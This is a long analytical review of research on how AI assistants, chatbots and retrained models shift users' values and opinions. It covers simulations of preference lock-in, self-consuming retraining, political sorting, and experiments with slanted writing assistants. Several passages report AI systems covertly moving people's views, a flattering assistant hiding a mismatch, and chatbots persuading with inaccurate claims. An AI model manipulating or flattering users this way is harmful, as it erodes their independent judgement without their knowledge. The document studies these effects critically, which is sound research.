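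Users may not notice the problem, because they compare the assistant with themselves rather than with conditions. In the model, users become less likely to delegate a task as the assistant's picture of their values becomes less accurate. With the default sensitivity, a distance of 0.2 between that picture and the user's values still leaves an 82 per cent chance of delegation, although the user is 0.70 behind conditions and the assistant 0.90. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", which a flattering assistant makes worse by hiding the mismatch. However, their model lets use affect only how many tasks the assistant performs. The assistant's pull on the user's values stays the same however little the person uses it, so the model doesn't capture someone who escapes that pull by using it less.

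### What the simulations found

Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants with values on 60 dimensions, 40 shared by everyone and 20 specific to a local group. Under steady change, users did worse as the assistants' pull increased. After a sudden change in conditions, users also took longer to regain 90 per cent of their earlier benefit when the pull was stronger. Recovery was especially slow when the pull was above 0.25 and the learning rate was below 0.1.

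In a shorter run of 150 steps, a large shock came at step 30. Users whose assistants had a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 remained far from what suited the new conditions and kept using their assistants heavily. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but their equations imply only a long delay. They prove that the effect of any single shock fades, and if conditions then stay still, an isolated user and assistant eventually catch up. With the default learning rates, the remaining gap halves about every 14 steps without an assistant, every 32 with a pull of 0.1 and every 89 with a pull of 0.5. The run ended 120 steps after the shock, too soon for the second group to recover.

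Assistants can have a longer-lasting effect if conditions depend partly on what people value. In one extension, institutions move toward the average user's values while an outside force, such as new technology, keeps pushing them forward. If institutions close a tenth of their gap to users in each step and the other parameters match the table, conditions without assistants change at half the speed of the outside force. With assistants whose learning rate is 0.05, they change at an eighth of that speed. Users and institutions slow each other down, and someone who measured only the gap between them might underestimate the assistants' effect.

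The model also produces homogenisation, but the personal assistants don't cause it. If two groups face fixed conditions at +1 and −1, and each gives as much weight to the other group as to its own conditions, they settle at +⅓ and −⅓ however strongly the assistants pull. By then each assistant matches its user, so it no longer exerts any pull. Wu and colleagues' platform made people more alike because relying on it reduced the weight they gave to their innate opinions, whereas the assistant's pull doesn't weaken the user's own learning.

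Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady change, any increase in the assistant's pull makes the total outcome worse, so the best fixed pull is as close to zero as possible. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, under which the assistant's picture of the user is always out of date and the assistant offers no benefit, since it neither saves time nor supplies information. The result shows the harm an outdated picture can do, but it isn't an argument against personalised assistants in general.

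### An assistant that loosens its hold

To fix this, Tomašev and colleagues let the assistant's pull on users vary. The pull weakens in proportion to the square of the distance between a user's values and the values that suit current conditions, and it returns toward its usual level once the user has caught up. In a simulated shock with a usual pull of 0.8, this let users move away from their old values, whereas a constant pull would have kept them nearby. But if the assistant's learning rate stayed low, its estimate of their preferences remained near the old values and drew users back when the pull returned. Raising the learning rate during the change prevented this.

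Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real system can't directly observe how far a user is from what conditions call for, so it would need a substitute measure. They also warn that fast adjustment could make a real system oscillate. A more basic problem is that the model treats every change in conditions as one that users should follow. They note that some changes may be harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an attachment to older values might then protect people. The assistant would need a standard for deciding when to hold users less strongly to older values, and if the developer supplies that standard, it may bring the developer's own position into the system.

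### Why fast updating helps an assistant but can harm an aggregator

In the model of a personal assistant, faster learning reduces harm. But fast updating can mean that no training weight works for every population in a range in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where the aggregator is shared. The results differ because the models differ in whose views the system returns to users and in what counts as a good outcome.

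A personal assistant models only its own user's values. If it learns quickly, its model nearly matches what the user currently thinks and has little effect on the user. A shared aggregator also passes other people's views to each user, so if it updates quickly, it feeds any imbalance of influence back into the group.

The aggregator model also has a fixed target, the group's original information, which a long memory helps to preserve. In the assistant model, the target moves, so old values become outdated. A shared aggregator in a changing world would have to preserve the group's information while keeping up with change. Suppose everyone faces the changing conditions in the table and relies on one aggregator that keeps 98 per cent of its previous output, roughly the memory needed in the earlier example. Its learning rate is then 0.02, and the average user's lag is 1.6, more than twice the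 lag with the slow personal assistant.

A developer therefore can't decide on technical grounds alone how long a system should remember users' past preferences. When users have gradually come to like long answers, a long memory helps if their earlier taste deserves protection, but does harm if they have good reasons for the new one.

### Who decides which influence is legitimate

Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that asking users which kinds of influence they accept can't settle which kinds are acceptable. He uses "manipulation" for any action that alters society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits whoever took the action. He sorts manipulations by what they affect and by whether they occur during the system's design or after it is in use.

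| What it affects | In the design | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing: who counts | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement: how the system learns people's values | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation: how it combines them | Draw unfair boundaries, as in gerrymandering | None |

Most cases would be far milder. A chatbot company might count only paying customers, or ask raters which answer is more thorough when it wants to know which is better. A chatbot that gradually changes its users' tastes would count as assimilation, but without the force. The empty cell is questionable because retraining a chatbot can change which answer wins without changing anyone's preferences.

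Baum's definition of manipulation deliberately includes good influence. Teaching ethics changes students' values, and he thinks it should continue. Somebody must therefore separate good manipulations from bad ones, and he argues that the standard can't come from society's aggregate values, because the standard helps determine those values. Suppose a chatbot has moved most of its users from 40 to 80 on the length scale. In a vote now, they might approve of the change even if they would have rejected it beforehand, so choosing which vote counts means deciding whether the change was legitimate.

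The argument is strongest when the two votes disagree. If people would approve of an influence both before and after it, as Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD rule requires, a developer doesn't have to choose between the votes. But someone still has to decide who may vote, and requiring approval from every possible version of a person will often rule out all influence. Baum concludes that designers need either a separate ethical standard for manipulation or an ethical framework that does not rest on aggregate values.

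In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that developers measure and govern how a system influences people's preferences over time, instead of only trying to satisfy them. Under this standard, people's values should stay coherent and well grounded in knowledge as they develop, and people should endorse the changes on reflection. The system should also stay within limits on manipulation and leave people better able to act when the future is uncertain.

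Their proposal builds on the idea that preferences have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. A developer could use these layers to judge some changes. If someone already wants to understand statistics, a new preference for longer explanations serves that goal, while a new preference for flattering answers probably works against it. In Bob's case, the requirement that values be well grounded counts against the conspiracy theories because they are false, but it is less useful for judging a taste for long answers.

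The requirement of reflective endorsement is vulnerable to the influence it is supposed to check, because Bob endorses the conspiracy theories once he believes them. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that asking people about their preferences helps form those preferences. For instance, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

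People's accounts of their own reasons may also be unreliable. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five kidney sessions to score how much each fact had influenced them. The participants who answered most consistently gave scores that differed most from the weights inferred from their choices. They apparently used few facts but said many had influenced them. The difference between groups was borderline statistically significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the facts instead of scoring them.

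## Simulations of repeated retraining on user feedback

In most of the models discussed so far, the system passes on a single number, such as an average or an estimate of one user's values. A chatbot or an image generator instead produces many different outputs. In a process researchers call curation, the current model produces several candidates, people keep the one they prefer, and the developer trains the next model on the outputs they kept. A model trained on its own outputs in this way is called self-consuming. After enough rounds, its outputs can become nearly uniform even if nobody's preferences change.

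### How a modest preference takes over

Suppose a model writes long and short answers equally often and shows each user two answers, of which the user keeps one. Users who see one of each keep the long one 60 per cent of the time. A quarter of the pairs contain two long answers and half contain one of each, so long answers make up 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 55 per cent of what users keep. The next model, trained on the kept answers, writes long ones 55 per cent of the time. In the second round, 30.25 per cent of the pairs contain two long answers and 49.5 per cent are mixed, so long answers make up 0.3025 + 0.495 × 0.60, or about 60 per cent, of what users keep.

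If p is the share of long answers, each round follows the rule

new p = p + 0.2 p(1 − p).

The share of long answers reaches 89 per cent after ten rounds and 99 per cent after twenty, although users still choose the long answer 60 per cent of the time. The share rises faster with larger sets of candidates. With a very large set, each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the share passes 98 per cent after ten rounds.

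The outcome also depends on whether the 60 per cent describes each user's choices or the share of users who prefer long answers. In this example, every user has the same leaning and chooses partly at random. If 60 per cent of users always wanted long answers and 40 per cent always wanted short ones, two candidates would give the same result. With three candidates, users who want short answers would find one more often, and the output would settle at 80 per cent long. With ten, it would settle at about 60 per cent, matching the split among users. Studies that assume the whole public shares a single preference leave out this possibility.

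### An owner and a public who both select

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop between two parties with fixed preferences. The owner, who represents the developer, selects outputs from the current pool and trains the next model on them. The public then selects from the new model's outputs, and its choices are added to the dataset. Both parties choose according to the exponential formula that underlies reward models. Over time, the original data become a negligible share of the dataset.

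The result depends on which outputs each party rates highest.

| Highest-rated outputs | What survives in the long run |
|---|---|
| The same for both parties | Those outputs, in their original proportions |
| Partly the same | Only the outputs that both rate highest |
| None in common | Among the owner's favourites, those the public likes best |

For example, the owner might rate answers of 100 and 200 words equally highly, while the public's favourites are 200 and 300 words. Only the 200-word answers survive. If the public instead wants 400 words and likes answers less the further they are from that length, the 200-word answers still survive, because they are the owner's favourites closest to 400 words. Variety also disappears if both parties have the same single favourite, since the model ends up producing nothing else.

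In the third case, the owner wins in the theory because the equations set the next model equal to the owner's selection from the current one. Falahati and colleagues attribute the win to a first-mover advantage, but order alone cannot explain it. If the model learned only from outputs that survived both selections, and the pools were large, each round would multiply an output's odds by one factor for the owner and one for the public, with the same result in either order. An owner who favoured short answers by 1.5 to 1 would then lose to a public that favoured long ones by 2 to 1.

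In a simulation with points on a plane, the owner's preference prevailed over the public's when their preferred regions didn't overlap, even though the public's selections were added to the data. This may be because the owner selected more strictly, keeping 100 points from a dataset of at least 1,000, while the public kept 50 of 200.

A second test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with two programs that selected sentences by word count. When both selected for four words, the average sentence length reached four within ten rounds. When their ranges didn't overlap, the average settled at around four words. Falahati and colleagues give the owner's range in that run as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The result supports their theorem only if the second range is correct.

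They also prove that when the parties' favourites differ, a loop of this kind cannot meet three conditions at once: each party's favourite survives, swapping the parties' preferences leaves the outcome unchanged, and the outcome does not depend on the first model's output. All the narrowing comes from selection and retraining, since the parties never respond to what they see.

### When the outputs change the preferences

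Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add such a response. They describe each output by a list of features and the public's preference by weights on the same features. An output's reward measures how well it matches the preference, and a number τ sets how strongly rewards determine choices. After each round, the public's preference moves toward the average output:

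new preference = (1 − b) × old preference + b × average features of the new output.

Here b is the public's reliance on the system. Suppose users have no preference between long and short answers, but the first model happens to write long ones 55 per cent of the time. Let b = 0.1 and τ = 5, with a very large set of candidates. The first selection changes nothing, but users have now read more long answers than short ones and acquire a slight taste for them, which the next selection amplifies. Long answers make up 70 per cent of the output after five rounds and 95 per cent after eight. By then, the users' preference has reached only about 27 per cent of its eventual strength. In this example, the human response creates the preference, and retraining then changes the output much faster than users' preferences change.

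If 55 per cent of the first model's answers had been short, the same process would have ended with short answers. Wei and colleagues prove that, without other training data, any output is a possible end state. An output takes over if its initial share is large enough and users' initial preference is close enough to its features. The result is a form of lock-in, in which the model's outputs and users' preferences reinforce each other indefinitely. The proof requires that no other output have the same features, since users could not tell the two apart.

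Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of pictures, for 20 rounds. In each round the model produced 10,000 images and simulated users kept 5,000 of them. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent. When they initially preferred cats, the output shifted towards cats instead. GPT-2 was retrained on news in the same way, and after ten rounds more than 90 per cent of its output was about sport.

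These runs provide little evidence about changing preferences. With b = 0.01, the users' initial preference still had a weight of 82 per cent after 20 rounds, so a fixed preference would have produced much the same result. When Wei and colleagues raised b to 0.3, aeroplane images became dominant more slowly. Users lost some of their preference for aeroplanes while they saw a balanced mix of images, then regained it as aeroplanes became common. Quick adaptation can therefore weaken a strong initial preference, although in the example with long answers it created one.

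Training was also slower than the theory implies. With τ = 5 and a very large set of candidates, the share of aeroplanes should rise from 10 to about 94 per cent in one round, but a second image generator had reached only 59 per cent after ten rounds. To explain the gap, Wei and colleagues point to declining image quality and the theory's assumption that each new model reproduces its training data exactly.

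### Mixing in a fixed reference dataset

A developer can add the same outside data in every round, for instance text that people wrote before they used the system. If f is the share of such reference data,

new output = f × reference data + (1 − f) × selected outputs.

The reference data affect the model in the same way that anchoring affects a person in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The table again shows results for users who, given one long answer and one short one, choose the long one 60 per cent of the time. Half of the answers in the reference data are long and half are short.

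| Reference share f | Long answers in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 55% |

If preferences also change, the question is whether the model and its users still settle at a single outcome wherever they started. Wei and colleagues prove that they do if

(1 − f) × [4e^(2τ) + (2 + 4τ)e^(4τ)] < 1.

Rewards in their model run from −1 to 1. The next table shows what the condition requires for different values of τ.

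| τ | Chance of choosing the better of two outputs whose rewards differ by 1 | Largest guaranteed share of selected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.28% |
| 5 | 99.3% | About one item in ten billion |

If preferences were fixed, the limit for τ = 1 would be 0.72 per cent, so changing preferences make the requirement stricter. The condition doesn't depend on the reliance b, so it applies whether users change slowly or quickly.

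The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in practice a much smaller reference share may be enough. In the image experiment, selected outputs made up 10 per cent of the training data, about a billion times the guaranteed limit for τ = 5. All ten classes stayed near 10 per cent whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats. Most of this result follows from the balanced reference dataset, which supplied the other 90 per cent of the training data. It gives every class at least 9 per cent of the total, so no class can exceed 19 per cent if the model reproduces its data. The two groups of users also largely kept their different initial preferences, so the runs do not show that preferences converge.

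A developer can use the same arithmetic to protect particular kinds of output. To keep a class above 8 per cent of the output when reference data make up a third of the total, the class needs about 24 per cent of the reference data. Wei and colleagues calculated the most efficient reference dataset for keeping frogs, horses, ships and trucks above that level. After 20 rounds, each of the four made up between 8.4 and 11.3 per cent of the output. The dataset contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, because the researchers hadn't chosen to protect them.

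Reference data can thus preserve outputs that repeated selection would eliminate, including the favourites of both the owner and the public in the loop that involves both. The impossibility theorem for that loop doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the original data become negligible. But whoever compiles the reference data gains a lasting influence on the output, much as a developer does by building in their own position. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to filter out particular content.

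### Users who choose among several models

Retraining can also make models diverge when users have several to choose from. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) studies models that each learn from their own audience. The simulated users keep the same political views and change only which model they use.

The researchers first measured how much an audience can change a model. They trained one copy of a language model on simulated feedback from an audience of 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, and another copy on feedback from an audience with the reverse split. The feedback came from OpinionQA, a dataset of answers to American opinion surveys. They then tested both copies on 160 other survey questions that divide the parties.

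| Model | Questions on which the two copies differed, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% |

In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. For Qwen, a large difference remained even on subjects the researchers had left out of training.

The percentages include some chance differences, and Törnberg and colleagues did not train pairs of models on identical audiences to measure how many. The feedback also makes the parties look more uniform than they are, because each simulated Democrat prefers whichever candidate answer has the most support among Democrats, even if nearly half of real Democrats disagree with it. The experiment shows that a strongly one-sided audience can push a model in a political direction, but it does not measure how far real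 audiences have done so.

Pooling feedback across audiences reduced disagreement between the copies. In single runs with a smaller model, the copies disagreed on 31.9 per cent of questions when each learned only from its own audience. The rate fell to 16.9 per cent when half of the feedback came from the whole population, and to 3.8 per cent when all of it did.

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Political positions run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and users cluster around −0.4 and 0.4. Users tend to choose a model close to their own position, and a number α sets how much closeness matters to them. Each model then updates by the rule

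new position = old position + 0.05 × (audience average − old position) − 0.01 × old position.

The last term pulls every model toward the centre. When the four models average 0 and α = 4, a model at 0.05 attracts an audience that averages about 0.08, which pulls the model right more strongly than the last term pulls it back. If α = 2, its audience averages only about 0.04, and the model moves back toward the centre. Small differences between models grow when α is above about 2.9 and shrink when it is below.

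In the main simulations, which used α = 4, the models moved apart. Their final positions correlated at 0.97 with their initial ones, so small chance differences at the start largely determined which model served which side. When the researchers shuffled the feedback before passing it to the models, the divergence almost disappeared, even though users still chose models by political fit. This sorting therefore drives models apart only if each model learns from the users it attracts.

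Whether this would happen in a real market depends on α, which nobody has measured directly. Törnberg and colleagues estimate it from an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among AI systems. Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by about 10 percentage points in one task and 20 in another. These gaps imply values of α from about 1 to 4, depending on how large a political difference people perceive between the systems. Most of that range lies below the tipping point. Nobody has tested whether users respond to the particular differences that one-sided feedback produces.

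Even when the models diverge, each ends up less extreme than its audience. Under the update rule, a model settles at five sixths of its users' average opinion, so one whose users average 0.32 ends at about 0.27. Users' opinions stay fixed throughout, so the study doesn't show what would happen if people also moved toward the model they had chosen.

A company could have one model adapt to each user instead of using separate models. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on balanced feedback that identified each user's party. The model then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24 per cent of new questions, so the political division now occurred within a single model rather than between models.

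### Believers who consult a language model

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which users' beliefs change. In each round, every user measures the same quantity with some random error. An AI system combines the users' beliefs and reports the result to them. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

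Let λ₁ be the trust the system places in each user's belief and λ₂ the trust each user places in the system, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. With n users, each round trip between the users and the system multiplies existing confidence by n λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a constant amount per round. Early errors then become permanent, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never reaches the true value. If the product is 1 or less, the group does reach it. With 100 users, a trust of 0.1 in each direction gives a product of exactly 1.

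This result depends on users never realising that the system learned from them, and on the system adding up their confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the product would equal λ₂. The group would then reach the truth as long as users trusted the system no more than they trusted themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people may place less trust in each voice as a group grows, so a large population need not exceed the threshold.

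The researchers also ran a simulation in natural language, separate from their analysis of real chats. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model from OpenAI, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that read all their statements and summarized them for the group. The simulated people then revised their opinions according to a level of trust the researchers had set, and another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier. Opinions on it began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended close together at about 0.9 after 200 rounds.

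This simulation did not retrain the model, so retraining cannot explain the result. Convergence is unsurprising, since everyone was following instructions to consult the same trusted source. The move to an extreme is more informative. If everyone had moved toward the average, the group would have stayed near 0.5, so something in how the language model summarises or revises opinions must have caused the shift. Because one model played both the authority and the public, the simulation can't separate a bias in the system from a bias in the simulated people, and real people might respond differently.

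### Why fresh data may not be enough

In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, users receive new evidence every round, but the group can still settle on a false belief because that evidence becomes an ever smaller part of what they rely on. In Falahati and colleagues' loop, the original data likewise stay in the dataset but lose their effect as selected outputs accumulate. Wei and colleagues' reference data work because they remain a constant share of the training data. To limit the feedback, a developer has to increase the amount of outside data as selected output grows.

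The outside data must also remain independent of the system. Suppose half of each training set is text people have just written themselves, and the other half is answers they selected from pairs, with the same 60 per cent preference for long ones. If people's own writing stays half long and half short, the model settles at 55 per cent long answers, as with a fixed reference dataset. But if the mix in their writing moves a tenth of the way toward the model's output in each round, both their writing and the model's output eventually become entirely long. The model then takes roughly 180 rounds to reach 95 per cent long answers, instead of 14 without the fresh text. Data collected before people used the system would prevent this drift but, like a long memory, would hold the model to people's earlier preferences.

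## Experiments in which a slanted system moves people's views

The models assume that people give a system's output some weight when they revise their views. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to a slanted system, a system with a different slant, or no system. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference in their views afterwards estimates the induced preference shift. None of the systems in these experiments learned from its users, so the experiments resemble the models in which the system's position is fixed rather than those with a full feedback loop.

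### Writing assistants that favour one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. For half of these participants, hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half that it is bad.

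In a survey after the task, 35 per cent of the unassisted participants said social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant moved the average answer by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 in the other direction. Because the two assistants had opposite effects, the mere presence of an assistant can't explain the result.

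The average stance of the posts, as rated by independent judges, moved about 0.5 standard deviations toward the assistant's side, more than twice the shift in the opinions participants reported in the survey. A developer who treated such posts as a record of users' opinions would overestimate how far those opinions had moved. Some participants probably accepted suggestions to save time, since the effect on the posts was largest among those who finished fastest. But only 11.5 per cent of sentences came entirely from the assistant, and the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on the task also shifted.

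Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose views the assistant's suggestions contradicted, 30 per cent called the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 10 per cent of those whose views they supported. After the task, Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants what they had believed before it, and the answers differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on the assistant. A few minutes with a slanted assistant may therefore distort people's memory of their original opinion. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, users need that memory to limit their drift.

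The researchers did not measure participants' opinions before the task, and they deliberately chose a strong slant and a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that the team found a similar effect with a second topic.

Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026. In the first, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in education. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without an assistant, and their opinions moved less. New information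 alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the shift, although the timing also differed, since people saw the list only before they began writing.

About 30 per cent of the participants with an assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. People chose whether to accept suggestions, so this group isn't a random sample. But that self-selection probably makes the measured shift smaller, because in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions.

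The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before each wrote about one of four topics. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for felons. Participants moved from their earlier opinions toward the assistant's, while the control group did not. Some participants received a warning about the bias before they wrote and others learned of it immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Roughly three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape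 views on social issues*.

This result does not support the idea that users push back against a system once they know it is slanted. However, a general warning from a researcher may have less effect than the distrust people develop when they catch a system in an error.

Nobody knows yet why the assistants had this effect. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's arguments easier to recall. If either of the first two explanations is right, the effect depends on writing, and people who only read a feed or a summary might be influenced less.

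### A slant that nobody requested

In both sets of writing experiments, the researchers had built in the slant. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model isn't instructed to slant its text. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments, in either text from Wikipedia or summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. For the default summaries, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For two other versions, they had it use a liberal or a conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate.

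Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

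The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal-leaning one, but the shift is only a tenth of a point and happens to cross 3.5.

The evidence for the default effect is also fragile. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries made no significant difference in any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each one. The liberal framing, by contrast, moved all three groups by about 0.2 points.

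Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard either, so the comparison shows that the two texts had different effects, not which was slanted. Shu and colleagues did find that GPT-4o tended to frame many similar events in a liberal way, even when it wasn't given the role of historian.

If the effect is real, a system can have a slant that nobody chose. But the experiment can't show whose views the slant reflects. Shu and colleagues note that bias can enter at several stages of training. The slant could come from the developer's decisions, the people who wrote the training text, or the people who rated the model's answers. In the last two cases, GPT-4o would be passing on the views of people whom its training weighted heavily, and readers would respond as they would to a slant the developer had introduced.

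### Comparing a chatbot's influence with deliberation

A shift toward a system's view isn't necessarily harmful, because the user may have learned something. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging such shifts against deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In these polls, a random sample of citizens states its views, receives balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again.

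In one experiment, 4,088 people in the United States rated policy proposals before and after chatting with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The 65 proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting rules, climate policy and the design of chatbots. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals they had rated, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers told the models not to reveal their names but otherwise left them in their default state.

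Among those who discussed the proposals, individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for the political questions and 1.30 for the questions about chatbots. These figures count changes in either direction, including changes people would have made anyway, so they overstate the models' influence.

Hewitt and colleagues then calculated the average shift for each proposal and compared it with the shift in four earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. The shifts were positively associated for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The group that talked about travel showed no such association, so the association came from discussing the issues, not merely from using a chatbot.

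Deliberation in the polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but the chats left it practically unchanged. The overall spread of views grew slightly after the chats, though not significantly more than in the travel group. The experiment thus did not find the homogenisation that the averaging models would predict if everyone heard the same output. Participants did not all hear the same thing, however, because a chatbot responds to what each person writes. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

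### Does agreement with deliberation make an influence legitimate?

Hewitt and colleagues call their standard procedural. People who disagree about taxes can't agree on which way a chatbot should move opinion, but they may agree that deliberation is a fair way to change minds, because it exposes people to opposing views and facts they didn't know, and lets them judge the reasons for themselves. If chatbots move people in the same direction as deliberation does, that counts in the chatbots' favour.

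However, the experiment compares only the results of the two processes. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a chatbot may reach the same result by very different means, such as using false claims to persuade people to support a good policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss policy with AI systems and with human persuaders, and found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether people felt that their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Users' sense of having been treated honestly is therefore a poor check on how a system persuaded them. Checking accuracy is not enough either, since the liberal and conservative histories in Shu and colleagues' experiment were both accurate but moved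 readers in opposite directions.

An association across many proposals can also hide a general slant. Suppose deliberation changed support for three proposals by −0.5, 0 and +0.5 points, and a chatbot changed it by +0.5, +1.0 and +1.5. The shifts correlate perfectly, yet the chatbot's are one point higher on every proposal, and it moved opinion on the first in the opposite direction. Detecting the slant requires comparing the size and direction of the shifts on each proposal.

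Deliberative polls are also open to question, because somebody selects the experts and the briefing material. Facts may change after a poll, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. They point out that a chatbot's results might sometimes differ from a poll's because the chatbot informed people better. They advise against training models to match the polls and recommend investigating large differences individually, especially any that would benefit the company behind the model. The comparison is more useful for finding suspicious cases than for showing that an influence is legitimate. A chatbot that consistently moved people in the opposite direction from deliberation would need an explanation, but one that agreed with the polls could still be misleading its users.

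### Fading, repetition and rival sources

No follow-up shows how long the effects in the experiments with writing assistants and histories last. The best evidence on duration comes from systems that researchers told to persuade, which may work differently. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on political attitudes remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, about 14 per cent of the original effect.

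A smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), seems to contradict this. It had about 50 participants and used a chatbot with a set moral aim. An index of how far people had moved toward that aim rose from 0.087 immediately after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. However, the index also rose after conversations with a neutral chatbot, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two conditions therefore grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, too small a change in a sample of this size to show that the effect strengthens with time.

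The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts this fading when people are anchored to their original views and the influence stops. Friends, news and other sources could also have pulled people back, and the follow-ups can't separate these explanations.

People use real writing assistants every day, so the effect of repeated use matters more than the effect of one session. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the experiment with histories, says that the experiment's modest effects "could compound" with frequent use. The experiment didn't test this, because participants read the summaries only once. Later sessions might add to the effect of the first, or they might do little because people have already heard the arguments.

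Participants also had one assistant, one chatbot or one version of history at a time. In daily life they would meet other sources, and when two fixed positions compete, the outcome depends on the weight of each, which an experiment with a single source does not measure. Using several chatbots might not provide much balance. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable difference in how their six models moved opinion, although participants rated the models quite differently.

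Nobody retrained these systems on what the participants wrote or came to think. Participants' posts shifted more than their survey answers, which suggests that retraining on users' text could matter, but the experiments don't test this.

### A rough value for reliance

The 2023 writing experiment allows a rough estimate of reliance, the weight b that users give to the system's output. Without an assistant, 35 per cent of participants said that social media is good. With the favourable assistant, 45 per cent did. Of the complete sentences that the assistants suggested, 86 per cent took the intended side. If we treat 86 per cent as the assistant's position on the same scale, the group closed this fraction of the gap:

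b = (45 − 35) / (86 − 35) ≈ 0.20.

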